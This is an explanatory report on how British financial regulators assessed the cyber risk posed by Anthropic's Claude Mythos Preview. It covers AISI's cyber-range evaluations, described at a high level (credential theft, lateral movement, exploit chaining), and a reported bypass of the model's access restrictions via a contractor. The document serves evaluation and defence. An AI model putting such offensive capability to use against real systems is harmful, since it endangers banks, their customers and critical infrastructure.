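# How British authorities assessed the cyber risk of Claude Mythos to finance

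## The British authorities responsible and the arrival of Claude Mythos

The American company Anthropic announced its artificial intelligence model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and work out how to attack through them. On 12 April Reuters (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials at the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and HM Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, about what the model might expose in critical IT systems.

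Financial firms had particular reason to worry because banks, insurers and exchanges run on large amounts of software, much of it from the same few suppliers, so a single flaw can expose several of them to attack at once. No single British body is responsible for the sector's defences. In a July 2026 letter to the chair of the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the financial authorities, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey called cyber resilience "inherently a shared responsibility" (Bailey, 2026). Following the British response therefore means distinguishing between six or seven institutions.

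### Who does what

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, includes the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of individual banks and insurers, and the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors the financial system as a whole. The FPC publishes its view of the risks twice a year. It can also state how quickly a vital service should be restored after a failure, though it does so only for payments, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*.

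The PRA has stronger powers, including the power to write binding rules for firms. To back up its supervision of resilience, it has pointed to the senior managers' regime, which makes named executives accountable for their part of the business, and to its power under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act to demand a report on a firm from an outside expert.

The FCA regulates how financial firms treat their customers and how markets behave. Both regulators oversee banks and insurers, which are known as "dual-regulated" firms. The government classes financial services as critical national infrastructure, and HM Treasury, the finance ministry, is the lead department for the sector's resilience. The Treasury does not supervise firms, but it decides which technology suppliers are so important that the regulators should oversee them directly, as "critical third parties". If a disruption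 could affect the whole sector, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury act together.

Technical knowledge of attacks comes from two other bodies, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. According to Bailey, it gives the financial authorities threat intelligence, technical expertise and national coordination. It does not supervise banks. AISI is a newer research body with a narrower remit, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests what the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, can do, and the NCSC and others turn its findings into advice for businesses. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as voluntary collaboration.

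Authorities and firms meet in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, or CMORG. Its members, about 25 in all, are retail and wholesale banks, insurers, the operators of market infrastructure such as payment systems and clearing houses, the financial authorities and the NCSC. A senior PRA executive chairs it jointly with one from UK Finance, a trade body that represents more than 300 firms, according to Raconteur. CMORG keeps a register of the sector's main operational risks. In 2024 it ran SIMEX 24, an exercise that simulated a major infrastructure failure forcing the whole sector to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England (2024). Its AI Taskforce was publishing guidance by May 2025, as FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025) records. Both the group and its taskforce therefore already existed when Mythos arrived, and within a week Insurance Journal's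 *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the model was on both their agendas.

CMORG has no power to issue orders. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, firms may use or ignore the group's guidance, which is neither a rule nor a supervisory expectation.

None of these bodies licenses AI models. The regulators have powers over financial firms and over a few of their suppliers that the Treasury designates. The authorities would therefore have to act on any conclusions about Mythos mainly through the defences and recovery plans of the firms they supervise.

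### The operational resilience rules

Those plans already fell under legal rules on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep its important services running, or to restore them in time, when something breaks. The PRA's rules date from March 2022, the FCA has parallel ones, and the Bank applies a near-identical set to market infrastructure. All of them assume that disruption will happen, so regulators focus more on how long customers can do without their bank than on whether the bank can keep every attacker out.

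Under the rules, a bank must first list its "important business services", which the PRA defines as services whose disruption could threaten the firm's own soundness or, for the larger firms, the financial stability of the UK. Sending customers' payments qualifies because it has identifiable users outside the bank who would notice a disruption at once. The payroll department does not qualify by itself. However, an internal function counts as part of an important service if the service cannot run without it. For example, if a risk system must clear each payment before it leaves the bank, the clearance step must be resilient too.

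Next the bank sets an "impact tolerance", the maximum tolerable level of disruption to that service. It must include a measure of time, such as 24 hours or the end of the day, and the bank can add others, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. To set the tolerance, the bank can consider the harm from longer and longer payment outages until it reaches the point where its soundness or the country's financial stability would be at risk. The tolerance must fall short of that point. A dual-regulated bank also sets a tolerance with the FCA's objectives in mind, and the two tolerances may differ.

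The FPC also expects the system to complete critical payments by the end of the value date, the day on which the money is due. A bank at the centre of the payment system would therefore struggle to justify a tolerance of several days.

The bank must be able to stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, which it has to identify and rehearse. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience*, issued with the PRA and FCA in 2021, uses a stricter wording for market infrastructure, "extreme but plausible". A bank might rehearse an attack in which an intruder corrupts its payment records, to see whether it can find clean data, rebuild the system and clear the queue before the day ends. The Investment Association (2021), the fund managers' trade body, told its members that such exercises are meant to reveal weak points. Where the bank falls short, it needs a plan and a timetable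 for fixing the problem, even if a supplier runs the system. If it breaches a tolerance in a real incident, both regulators expect to be told, according to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*.

The rules allow a bank to delay restoring a service when it cannot vouch for its data, since keeping the service off may do less harm. The FPC wants firms to have a substitute ready for such cases, such as an overdraft that lets customers still buy things while the ordinary payment cannot go through.

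Alongside the paper exercises, the regulators use a test called CBEST. An accredited outside company runs a simulated attack, based on current threats, on a firm's live systems to see whether it can get in and whether the defenders notice.

This framework suited a model like Mythos very well in one respect. Firms must set their tolerances without regard to the cause or probability of a disruption, so the rules covered attacks by such a model before anyone had built one. The weakness is that somebody has to judge what counts as "plausible", and that judgement becomes outdated. Bailey wrote in July that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as severe but plausible by making attacks faster, larger in scale and more complex. A bank that passed its own tests in 2025 may have tested itself against too mild an attack.

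The PRA will not generally accept a complicated business model as an excuse for missing a tolerance, but it says rapid technological change may be a reason, since firms need time to adapt. The arrival of Claude Mythos in April 2026 seems a strong example of such change.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

An attacker needs two easily confused skills, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let an intruder in or cause damage, and an exploit is the input or program that uses it. Many known flaws are never exploited because exploits are difficult to write.

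Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, described a large advance in both. The company said that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled humans, and that in a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. It also chained together several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. The maintainers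 had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic published.

The company's claims about its own product warrant some caution, but outside evidence supports them. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks for *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which called the model a major advance in exploit development.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, not a dedicated hacking tool, and Anthropic attributed its cyber skills to its strength in coding and reasoning. This matters for regulators because it implies that other developers will reach the same level of cyber skill simply by making better models, as OpenAI did within weeks with GPT-5.5.

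The same skills are useful to attackers and defenders, so Anthropic gave defenders access first. It said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. It wanted first to develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to test them on a less risky model. In the meantime, Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

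Willison (2026), an independent developer, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, published the same day. But it meant that most firms the PRA supervises would have to prepare for a model they could not try, because JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners and none of the partners was British. Later in April, according to Raconteur, Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had bypassed the restriction and reached Mythos Preview through one of its contractors' systems.

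### What AISI's tests found

The British government had better information than most banks because Anthropic gave AISI early access to Mythos. Before the first industry meeting, City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had called Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". AISI published its results the same month.

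It runs two kinds of test. The simpler kind consists of self-contained tasks that each test a particular skill, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a website. In many of them, the model must find and exploit a weakness to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

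AISI also uses these narrow tasks to track how quickly models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, having timed real experts on just over a third of them, and then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a margin the tests could no longer measure. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI would not say whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump.

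Attacking a company takes more than breaking into one machine, so AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. In "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network, the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides this attack into 32 steps and nine milestones, including scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from one computer to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" is built around operational technology, the kind of system that controls industrial equipment.

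Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's price for Glasswing participants, once their credits ran out, was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At that price, an attempt would cost at most $12,500.

| Model | Results published | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | No completions; 16 of 32 steps on average | No completions |
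| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | No completions |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completions |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, dates to Wednesday 13 May. With only ten attempts, the rise from three completions to six could be partly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the "Cooling Tower" result, since no earlier model had finished that range. The first version's failure there was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. A supervisor should probably have worried most that Anthropic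 had produced the newer version by training the same model further, and that the official measure of the threat was out of date within about a month.

However, the ranges are easy targets, as AISI acknowledged. The networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. Nobody is defending them, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, interpreted the results in the same way.

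The financial authorities most needed to know how a model like Mythos would perform against a large bank's security team, and neither CBEST nor AISI's ranges test this. CBEST uses human attackers against a bank that is defending itself, while the AI models in AISI's ranges attack a network with no active defenders. A big bank is a much harder target than "The Last Ones", but a small lender, or a minor supplier to several large banks, may not be.

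The tests may also have understated Mythos Preview's abilities. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected that it would have done better with a higher limit. When estimating the trend on narrow tasks, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare them over time, and it acknowledged that this understated their abilities.

All these figures date from spring 2026, and stronger models have followed. By October, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to vetted security teams, and AISI had moved on to testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

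## MPs' charge of "wait and see" and the Bank's reply, January to April 2026

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026, eleven weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. It accused the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the phrase in a letter dated 1 April, six days before the announcement. The Committee did not publish her letter until 16 April, when Mythos was in the news, and reporters covered the letter and the model together. Neither the report nor the letter was written with such a model in mind, and both dealt mainly with other risks.

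### What the MPs heard

*AI in financial services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW, describes the inquiry as asking whether the regulators should do more to manage AI's effects on consumers and financial stability. The MPs sent questions to AI providers in September 2025 and heard from the regulators at their third hearing on 15 October. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, and Tom Mutton, a Bank director, appeared alongside Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, and David Geale, who runs the FCA's payments and digital finance work.

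The Treasury Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2025), contains an early version of the January charge. Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the Committee, told the witnesses that both regulators seemed to be monitoring AI at every level, then asked, "are you waiting for something to go wrong before you act?" Geale replied that FCA supervisors "are not coders" and would not inspect a firm's model. They would check what a product was meant to do for customers, what it did in practice and what controls the firm had. Another MP, John Grady, asked whether any witness knew of a regulator telling a firm that its management of AI was not good enough. Geale knew of no case specific to AI but said the FCA had taken enforcement action in the high-cost, short-term credit market where a firm did not understand its own algorithm.

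Hall said AI could threaten the whole system through large institutions taking on too much risk, through markets such as the government bond market, and through services such as payments, where the danger often comes from suppliers or cyber attacks. He called all three "hypothetical future worlds" and said it was too early for the FPC to recommend new powers.

The witnesses had a serious argument for holding back on AI rules. Rusu said that if the FCA had written a rule on AI, it could by then have been thinking of changing it. Some other jurisdictions had classed credit decisions as high-risk, she said, but the FCA had since seen customers do better in some cases when a lender used AI. Hall said that "technology agnostic" rules set the result a firm must achieve and let it choose the tools, so a firm that adopts a new technology already knows what the regulator expects. Mutton added that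 about 70% of firms' uses of AI were of low importance.

However, Mutton reported that only 34% of managers felt they fully understood the models their firms were using. That worried Chris Coghlan, an MP. In 2007, for an investment bank in New York, he had audited the models behind collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans at the centre of the 2008 crisis. "I didn't have a clue what was in those models," Coghlan said. He doubted that anyone at the bank did, except perhaps the mathematicians who had built them. Hall accepted the comparison. Some firms had lost heavily in the crisis because they did not realise how much depended on the assumption that borrowers across America would not all get into trouble at once. An AI model could have a similar weakness that went unnoticed until conditions changed.

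Mutton named cyber attacks first when listing the material risks, but only three of the session's 76 numbered questions, all from Harriett Baldwin, were about intruders getting into systems. Rusu told her that AI was making attacks faster, more numerous and more sophisticated, but that security software and patches were improving incrementally, without "a massive step change". Although that last remark was about defensive technology, it suggests how gradual the change looked six months before Mythos. Baldwin then asked whether the Bank's back-up plan was pen and paper, which the NCSC had recommended that week. Mutton, who was not responsible for the Bank's security, said he was not the best person to ask, which Baldwin did not find very reassuring.

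### The January report

When the MPs reported, they had evidence that more than 75% of British financial firms were using AI, with insurers and international banks furthest ahead. The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’* lists the harms witnesses had warned about. Most would affect consumers: credit and insurance decisions that nobody can explain, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, bad financial advice from AI search engines, and fraud. The MPs had also heard about risks to the financial system as a whole. Trading programs might all sell at once, firms relied heavily on a few American technology companies, and AI could increase the number and scale of cyber attacks.

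Britain had no AI-specific financial regulation, so the Bank and the FCA were supervising firms' use of AI under their existing rules. The MPs accepted that detailed rules are hard to write for a technology that changes quickly, but complained that firms could not tell how the existing rules applied. This lack of clarity could hurt consumers and slow adoption. The Committee had heard that uncertainty about who would be responsible for any harm was discouraging firms from more advanced uses of AI.

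The Committee, which can only make recommendations, wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on who within a firm is accountable when AI causes harm. It also recommended that HM Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the same deadline. It said the FPC should use its formal power to make a recommendation to the Treasury if the Treasury was slow to act.

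The demand for designations had the strongest evidence behind it, because it didn't depend on forecasts about AI. Hall had told the October hearing that, in the regulators' 2024 survey, the three biggest providers accounted for almost 75% of firms' cloud services and 45% of their AI models, and that the AI share had nearly doubled since 2022. Late in 2025 a failure at Amazon Web Services temporarily halted parts of Lloyds Banking Group and of HMRC, the tax authority. In *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, an article for City AM, Hillier pointed out that the government had held the power to bring such suppliers under oversight for a year and had not designated one.

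Her claim that firms had moved beyond using AI for administration is harder to assess, because three-quarters of firms may well use AI in some form while most of those uses remain minor, as Mutton had said.

On the day of the report, a Treasury spokesperson promised that "we will not wait around" and pointed to a new "AI champion" for financial services. The government appointed two unpaid champions, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds, to speed up the safe adoption of AI. This role differed considerably from what the MPs had asked for.

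### Breeden's letter of 1 April

The Bank replied in full by letter on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed with the MPs that AI would have broad and lasting effects on finance but did not accept that the Bank was waiting to see what they were. She wrote that the Bank was "proactively promoting the responsible adoption of new technologies" and would "not hesitate to act when justified".

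To support this, she set out several years of work on individual firms. In 2022 the Bank and the FCA explained in a discussion paper how their rules applied to AI and asked whether the rules needed to change. Many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using AI safely, although some wanted live guidance or examples of best practice, and some worried about the growing use of outside suppliers' models and data. In 2023 the PRA issued principles on model risk management, which tell banks how to test and control the mathematical models they rely on. The principles apply to any technology, but the PRA deliberately included points relevant to AI. In October 2025 it followed them up with two sessions for the chief risk officers of 21 firms (Bank of England, *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The topics included how to explain a model's output and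 how to monitor a model in use. The PRA had also made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for 2026, so its supervisors would raise the subject with firms.

Other work concerned the system as a whole. In April 2025 the FPC had named four areas to watch:

- banks' and insurers' use of AI in their main financial decisions
- the use of AI in financial markets
- operational risks from the suppliers of AI services
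- changes in the cyber threat from outside.

The first three are about AI that financial firms use or buy, and only the last covers attackers using a model like Mythos.

The Bank was gathering evidence through roundtables with banks and insurers and through a survey that it runs with the FCA every two years, with a fourth edition due in 2026. In May 2025 the two regulators had also set up the AI Consortium to discuss AI with outside experts and practitioners. Its members were working on four topics, none of them about attackers: dependence on a few suppliers, AI's spread into areas such as credit assessment and trading, how to explain the output of generative AI, and how AI might speed up contagion between markets.

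A separate part of the letter dealt with investment in AI across the economy. Breeden warned of a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices, growing debt behind data centres and other AI infrastructure, and losses for lenders to software companies that might lose business to AI. These risks matter for financial stability but are unrelated to hacking.

She did mention cyber risk in several places. CMORG's AI Taskforce had published two severe but plausible scenarios, in which attackers use new AI technologies, for firms to test themselves against. The Bank was working with a G7 group of cyber experts, and with AISI on the risks that frontier AI agents might pose to financial stability. It also intended to include AI in the sector's cyber and operational tests. The Bank was therefore aware of the danger before Anthropic announced Mythos. The two scenarios were the most concrete of these items,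 but they came from a group whose guidance is voluntary for firms.

On the same day, the Bank published the FPC's latest judgement in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The FPC had found little evidence that firms were using the more advanced forms of AI in ways that would threaten the financial system. Few, for example, seemed to be using them to decide on loans, price insurance or make core trading decisions. One important reason was that firms thought such systems too unpredictable and hard to interpret for these tasks. But the FPC expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly, because firms intended to use more advanced AI and the technology was improving.

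The FPC was most concerned about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A bank deciding whether to let such a system make payments will weigh its own costs and savings, but it may give too little weight to the harm to others, such as more payments fraud or sharper market swings. The FPC therefore asked the Bank and the FCA to look further into agentic AI in payments and markets.

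Mythos did not prove this judgement wrong, because the FPC had measured how far financial firms had adopted AI. Adoption is a very poor measure of the danger from attackers, since Mythos can find flaws in the software of a bank that uses no AI at all. The FPC listed cyber risk among the channels it had considered, but published no separate finding on what attackers could now do with AI.

### The replies in April

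The Treasury Committee released the three official replies in its *7th Special Report* (2026) just after midnight on 16 April, nine days after Mythos was announced. The broadcaster CNA led its report with the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations, then said that Mythos had brought AI risks to finance into sharper focus the week before. It also quoted Governor Bailey's remark that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Breeden had described the Bank's tests before Mythos was announced, and the simulations concerned herding, in which AI trading agents all buy or sell together, but a reader of CNA's report could easily have taken the tests for a response to Mythos.

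All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label, according to *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026). The Treasury wrote that it supported safe adoption, not adoption at any cost. It disputed that the framework was ineffective, saying that firms already had to manage risks from technology, including AI. Lucy Rigby, the economic secretary to the Treasury, said that officials were still gathering evidence on critical third parties and that she expected to make the first decisions within the year. She would not name the companies under consideration, to protect the integrity of the process. Her reply fell short of the MPs' request for a commitment to designate the major providers by the end of 2026.

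The FCA defended its method more boldly. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quoted it as saying it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because of the nature of the technology. That was an odd defence against the complaint that firms lacked guidance, but the FCA also agreed to share examples of good practice. It pointed to its "supercharged sandbox", where firms can try out AI with the FCA's data and computing power, and to the Mills Review, a study of how AI will change retail finance into the 2030s. Part of its reply came close to the problem Mythos raised. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reported the FCA's view that AI's effect on cyber resilience required a system-wide response, and that the FCA was exploring new ways to help, including against adversaries who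 might use AI to attack British infrastructure.

Hillier was milder on the Bank than on the Treasury. She was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". She said the powers over critical third parties were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable". She also cited Mythos as evidence of how fast AI was moving and of the need for a proactive approach. The MPs had not predicted anything like it in January, but a sudden jump in capability supported her general argument that regulators should prepare before there is evidence of harm.

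### Monitoring, guidance and binding action

Breeden and the MPs disagreed partly because they meant different things by "taking action". A regulator can act in at least three ways. It can monitor firms, finding out what they are doing and what might go wrong. It can issue guidance on what it expects of them. Or it can bind them with a rule, or with an order to a particular firm.

By 1 April the Bank had done a lot of monitoring, through surveys, the FPC's assessments, the AI Consortium, roundtables and regular conversations with people in the markets. This shows that it was not ignoring AI, but does less to answer the MPs, who had never denied that the regulators were watching. Hillier had asked in October what they would do before something went wrong, and another survey is a weak answer to that. The Consortium was also not a route to new policy by itself, since the Bank of England's *Artificial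 Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) warn against treating its work as a sign of what the regulators will do.

The Bank's record on guidance was respectable. Its model risk principles had been in force since May 2024, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard described them as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite". But the principles deal with the models that banks themselves use, so a bank could follow them fully and still be slow to fix the flaws that an attacker's model finds.

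Breeden also argued that the industry welcomed the PRA's approach, and the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) supports this claim. Participants at all three meetings backed the existing framework, which they said gave them room to innovate within clear limits. Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) adds that they saw no need for more detailed guidance or rules. This evidence deserves only moderate weight, because regulated firms rarely ask for more regulation. However, Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported that industry participants thought the usual ways of validating and controlling models were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes. Breeden acknowledged that firms' risk management would have to evolve.

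Many in industry and academia had told the MPs that firms had little practical clarity. This need not contradict the roundtables, because the complaint was about the FCA, whose consumer rules require good outcomes in very general terms, while the roundtables were about the PRA's framework, which included principles written with AI in mind. The charge of leaving firms without clear guidance therefore seems more justified against the FCA than against the Bank.

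The Bank had made no rule specific to AI, and Breeden cited no case in which it had ordered a firm to change how it used AI. In November 2024 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA had published final rules for critical third parties, but these bound nobody until the Treasury designated a company. The Treasury was responsible for that delay, but the MPs had suggested that the FPC press it with a formal recommendation. Breeden said only that the FPC would continue to monitor the regime.

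The Bank's best defence is that it already had the operational resilience rules it most needed against cyber attacks, and these apply whatever the cause of a disruption. A rule on AI written in 2024 or 2025 would probably have dealt with credit scoring, chatbots and trading, the uses most discussed at the time, and done nothing about attackers. The MPs' best answer is that a general rule protects customers only if supervisors keep raising the standard as the threat grows, and that a regulator who waits for evidence of systemic risk may not get it until the crisis arrives. Both arguments are good. "Wait and see" unfairly described the Bank's monitoring and guidance, but it was reasonably accurate about new binding measures, where the Bank had chosen to wait and explained why.

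The MPs' recommendations would have done little to prepare for Mythos, so it does not settle the dispute in their favour. They wanted stress tests for market shocks and FCA guidance for firms using AI on their customers. Designating the big cloud providers would have helped most, because so many banks depend on them, but even the Committee had given the Treasury until the end of 2026 to do it.

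## The Bank's scenario work on AI, from Breeden's letter to plans for a stress test

In her letter of 1 April, Breeden neither accepted nor refused the MPs' call for AI-specific stress tests. She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable while the future of AI was so uncertain, then described three pieces of work that the Bank was already doing:

- estimating what investment in AI, and its development and adoption, might do to the economy and the main financial markets
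- adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of the financial sector
- working with foreign partners on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets.

Only the second had anything to do with attackers, and Breeden gave it a single sentence.

The idea of stress testing for AI was by then about eighteen months old. Breeden had discussed it in *Engaging with the Machine*, a speech at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority in October 2024. The FPC took it up in its April 2025 paper on AI, and Jonathan Hall raised it again before the MPs that October. An early worry was that trading firms with similar models and data might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, as the Bank warned in a policy paper summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. The Bank also thought AI might reduce such herding through better risk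 management and strategies tailored to individual investors.

### Three kinds of exercise

The term "stress test" can refer to very different exercises, which matters when judging what the Bank had agreed to do.

In a scenario analysis, Bank staff imagine an event and use economic models to estimate its effects. Firms cannot fail the exercise because they do not have to take part in it.

In a capital stress test, the Bank tests the largest lenders against the same imaginary recession and works out whether each lender's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would stay above a set minimum. The 2025 round covered lenders including HSBC, Barclays and Santander. The Bank concluded that the banking system could keep supporting growth even in much worse conditions than it expected, as Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears* reported. In the years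 between these tests, the Bank may run lighter desk-based exercises, and it expects to publish their results only in aggregate, according to the Bank of England's *BoE’s approach to stress testing the UK banking system*.

The third kind is the system-wide exploratory scenario, or SWES. The Bank of England's *Stress testing* describes it as a test of how an adverse scenario would affect a particular market or the whole financial system. Firms report how they would react to a shock, learn how the others reacted, and respond again over several rounds. There is no pass mark, because the Bank wants to find out how firms' decisions affect one another.

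The Bank of England found that in the first SWES, investors pulled cash out of money market funds and other funds, which then had to sell assets. Banks grew worried about whether borrowers would repay them, so they lent against government bonds for shorter periods, demanded more collateral and turned some borrowers away. Each bank was protecting itself sensibly, but together they made it harder for everyone else to raise cash, an effect that a model of one bank's balance sheet would probably have missed.

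The MPs had asked for tests that would build firms' readiness. The scenario analysis in the first strand of Breeden's reply could inform the FPC, but it could not meet that request by itself, because Bank staff can do such analysis without firms learning anything from it.

### A collapse in AI share prices

In that first strand, the Bank wanted to know how a range of paths for AI would affect the economy, markets and UK financial stability. The work would also help it check that its ordinary stress tests were broad enough to cover those paths.

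In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank published the result of a staff scenario in which investors lose faith in the profits and productivity they expect from AI, beginning in the United States. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters. The credit spread, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow, rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar stays weaker for a long time. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points.

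Few AI companies are listed in London, so most of the damage would reach Britain through finance. Higher credit spreads accounted for about half the fall in output (1.1 points), and lower share prices for about 36% (0.8 points). The Bank judged that the economic effects were no more severe than those in its 2025 capital stress test and its 2024 desk-based test, and UK banks had proved resilient in both.

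This shortcut is sensible because if banks can survive a worse recession with a different cause, the Bank doesn't need a new test to learn that they have enough capital for this one. However, the scenario left out much of what worried the FPC. In the Bank's analysis, the markets for American and British government bonds continued to work well, even though government debt rose relative to the size of the economy. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more significant if those markets had come under pressure.

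The FPC was particularly concerned that several weak points might fail at once. AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. Hedge funds' balances with the brokers who finance their share trading had grown by about 40% in a year. If AI shares fall, a fund that has borrowed to buy them may have to sell its government bonds, and the bond market might then work less smoothly than it did in the scenario.

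The published result also covers only one of the paths Breeden had mentioned, in which AI disappoints. AI could also hurt lenders by succeeding, for example if it took customers away from indebted software companies or left many borrowers out of work. The Bank left the effects on jobs for later work. For now, it planned to watch how much infrastructure AI companies could build, how they paid for it, what AI could do, and how quickly businesses and households adopted it.

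None of this was about cyber attacks. A bank with ample capital for the July scenario could still have been unable to send a payment after an attacker got into its systems. Mackinnon and Benjamin, two Bank directors, had pointed out to firms the year before that capital absorbs losses but doesn't repair a broken service.

### Cyber attacks in the Bank's tests

The Bank already had a suitable tool for the second strand in its cyber stress tests, which began with a pilot. It uses them to assess whether firms could keep vital services going after an attack, and what would happen to the rest of the financial system if they could not. The Bank completed two full rounds before Mythos, in 2022 and 2024. Both were voluntary and exploratory, and had no pass mark.

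The 2022 test dealt with ordinary customers' payments. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker, helped by a malicious insider, changes the payee details at two firms at once so that payments go to the wrong accounts. The firms confirm the attack outside business hours. Participating firms worked through the scenario on paper and could adapt it to their own systems if they kept it as severe. The Bank told them to assume that the attack had succeeded, so the test did not examine their defences. The Bank did not base the scenario on intelligence about real attackers or on known weaknesses.

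Firms can send payments by another route when one system fails, but Breeden and Mackinnon stressed that firms have to practise this at scale and check that the other route has enough capacity. Firms also need clean data from before the attack, which payment system operators are often best placed to supply, and should be ready to offer emergency cash or overdrafts on a large scale. Breeden and Mackinnon wanted the industry to agree in advance who would make urgent decisions at night, when the usual committees might be too slow.

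The test also led the FPC to add two exceptions to its end-of-day deadline for payments in March 2023. One covers cases where meeting the deadline would do more harm than missing it. The other covers cases where a bank cannot recover until a supplier or payment system has recovered.

In 2024 the Bank moved on to wholesale markets, where the customers are financial firms. Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) explained in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* that participants modelled an attack on settlement, when the buyer of a security pays and the seller hands it over. The three versions were a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer attack. Insurers and building societies took part as customers of the disrupted service.

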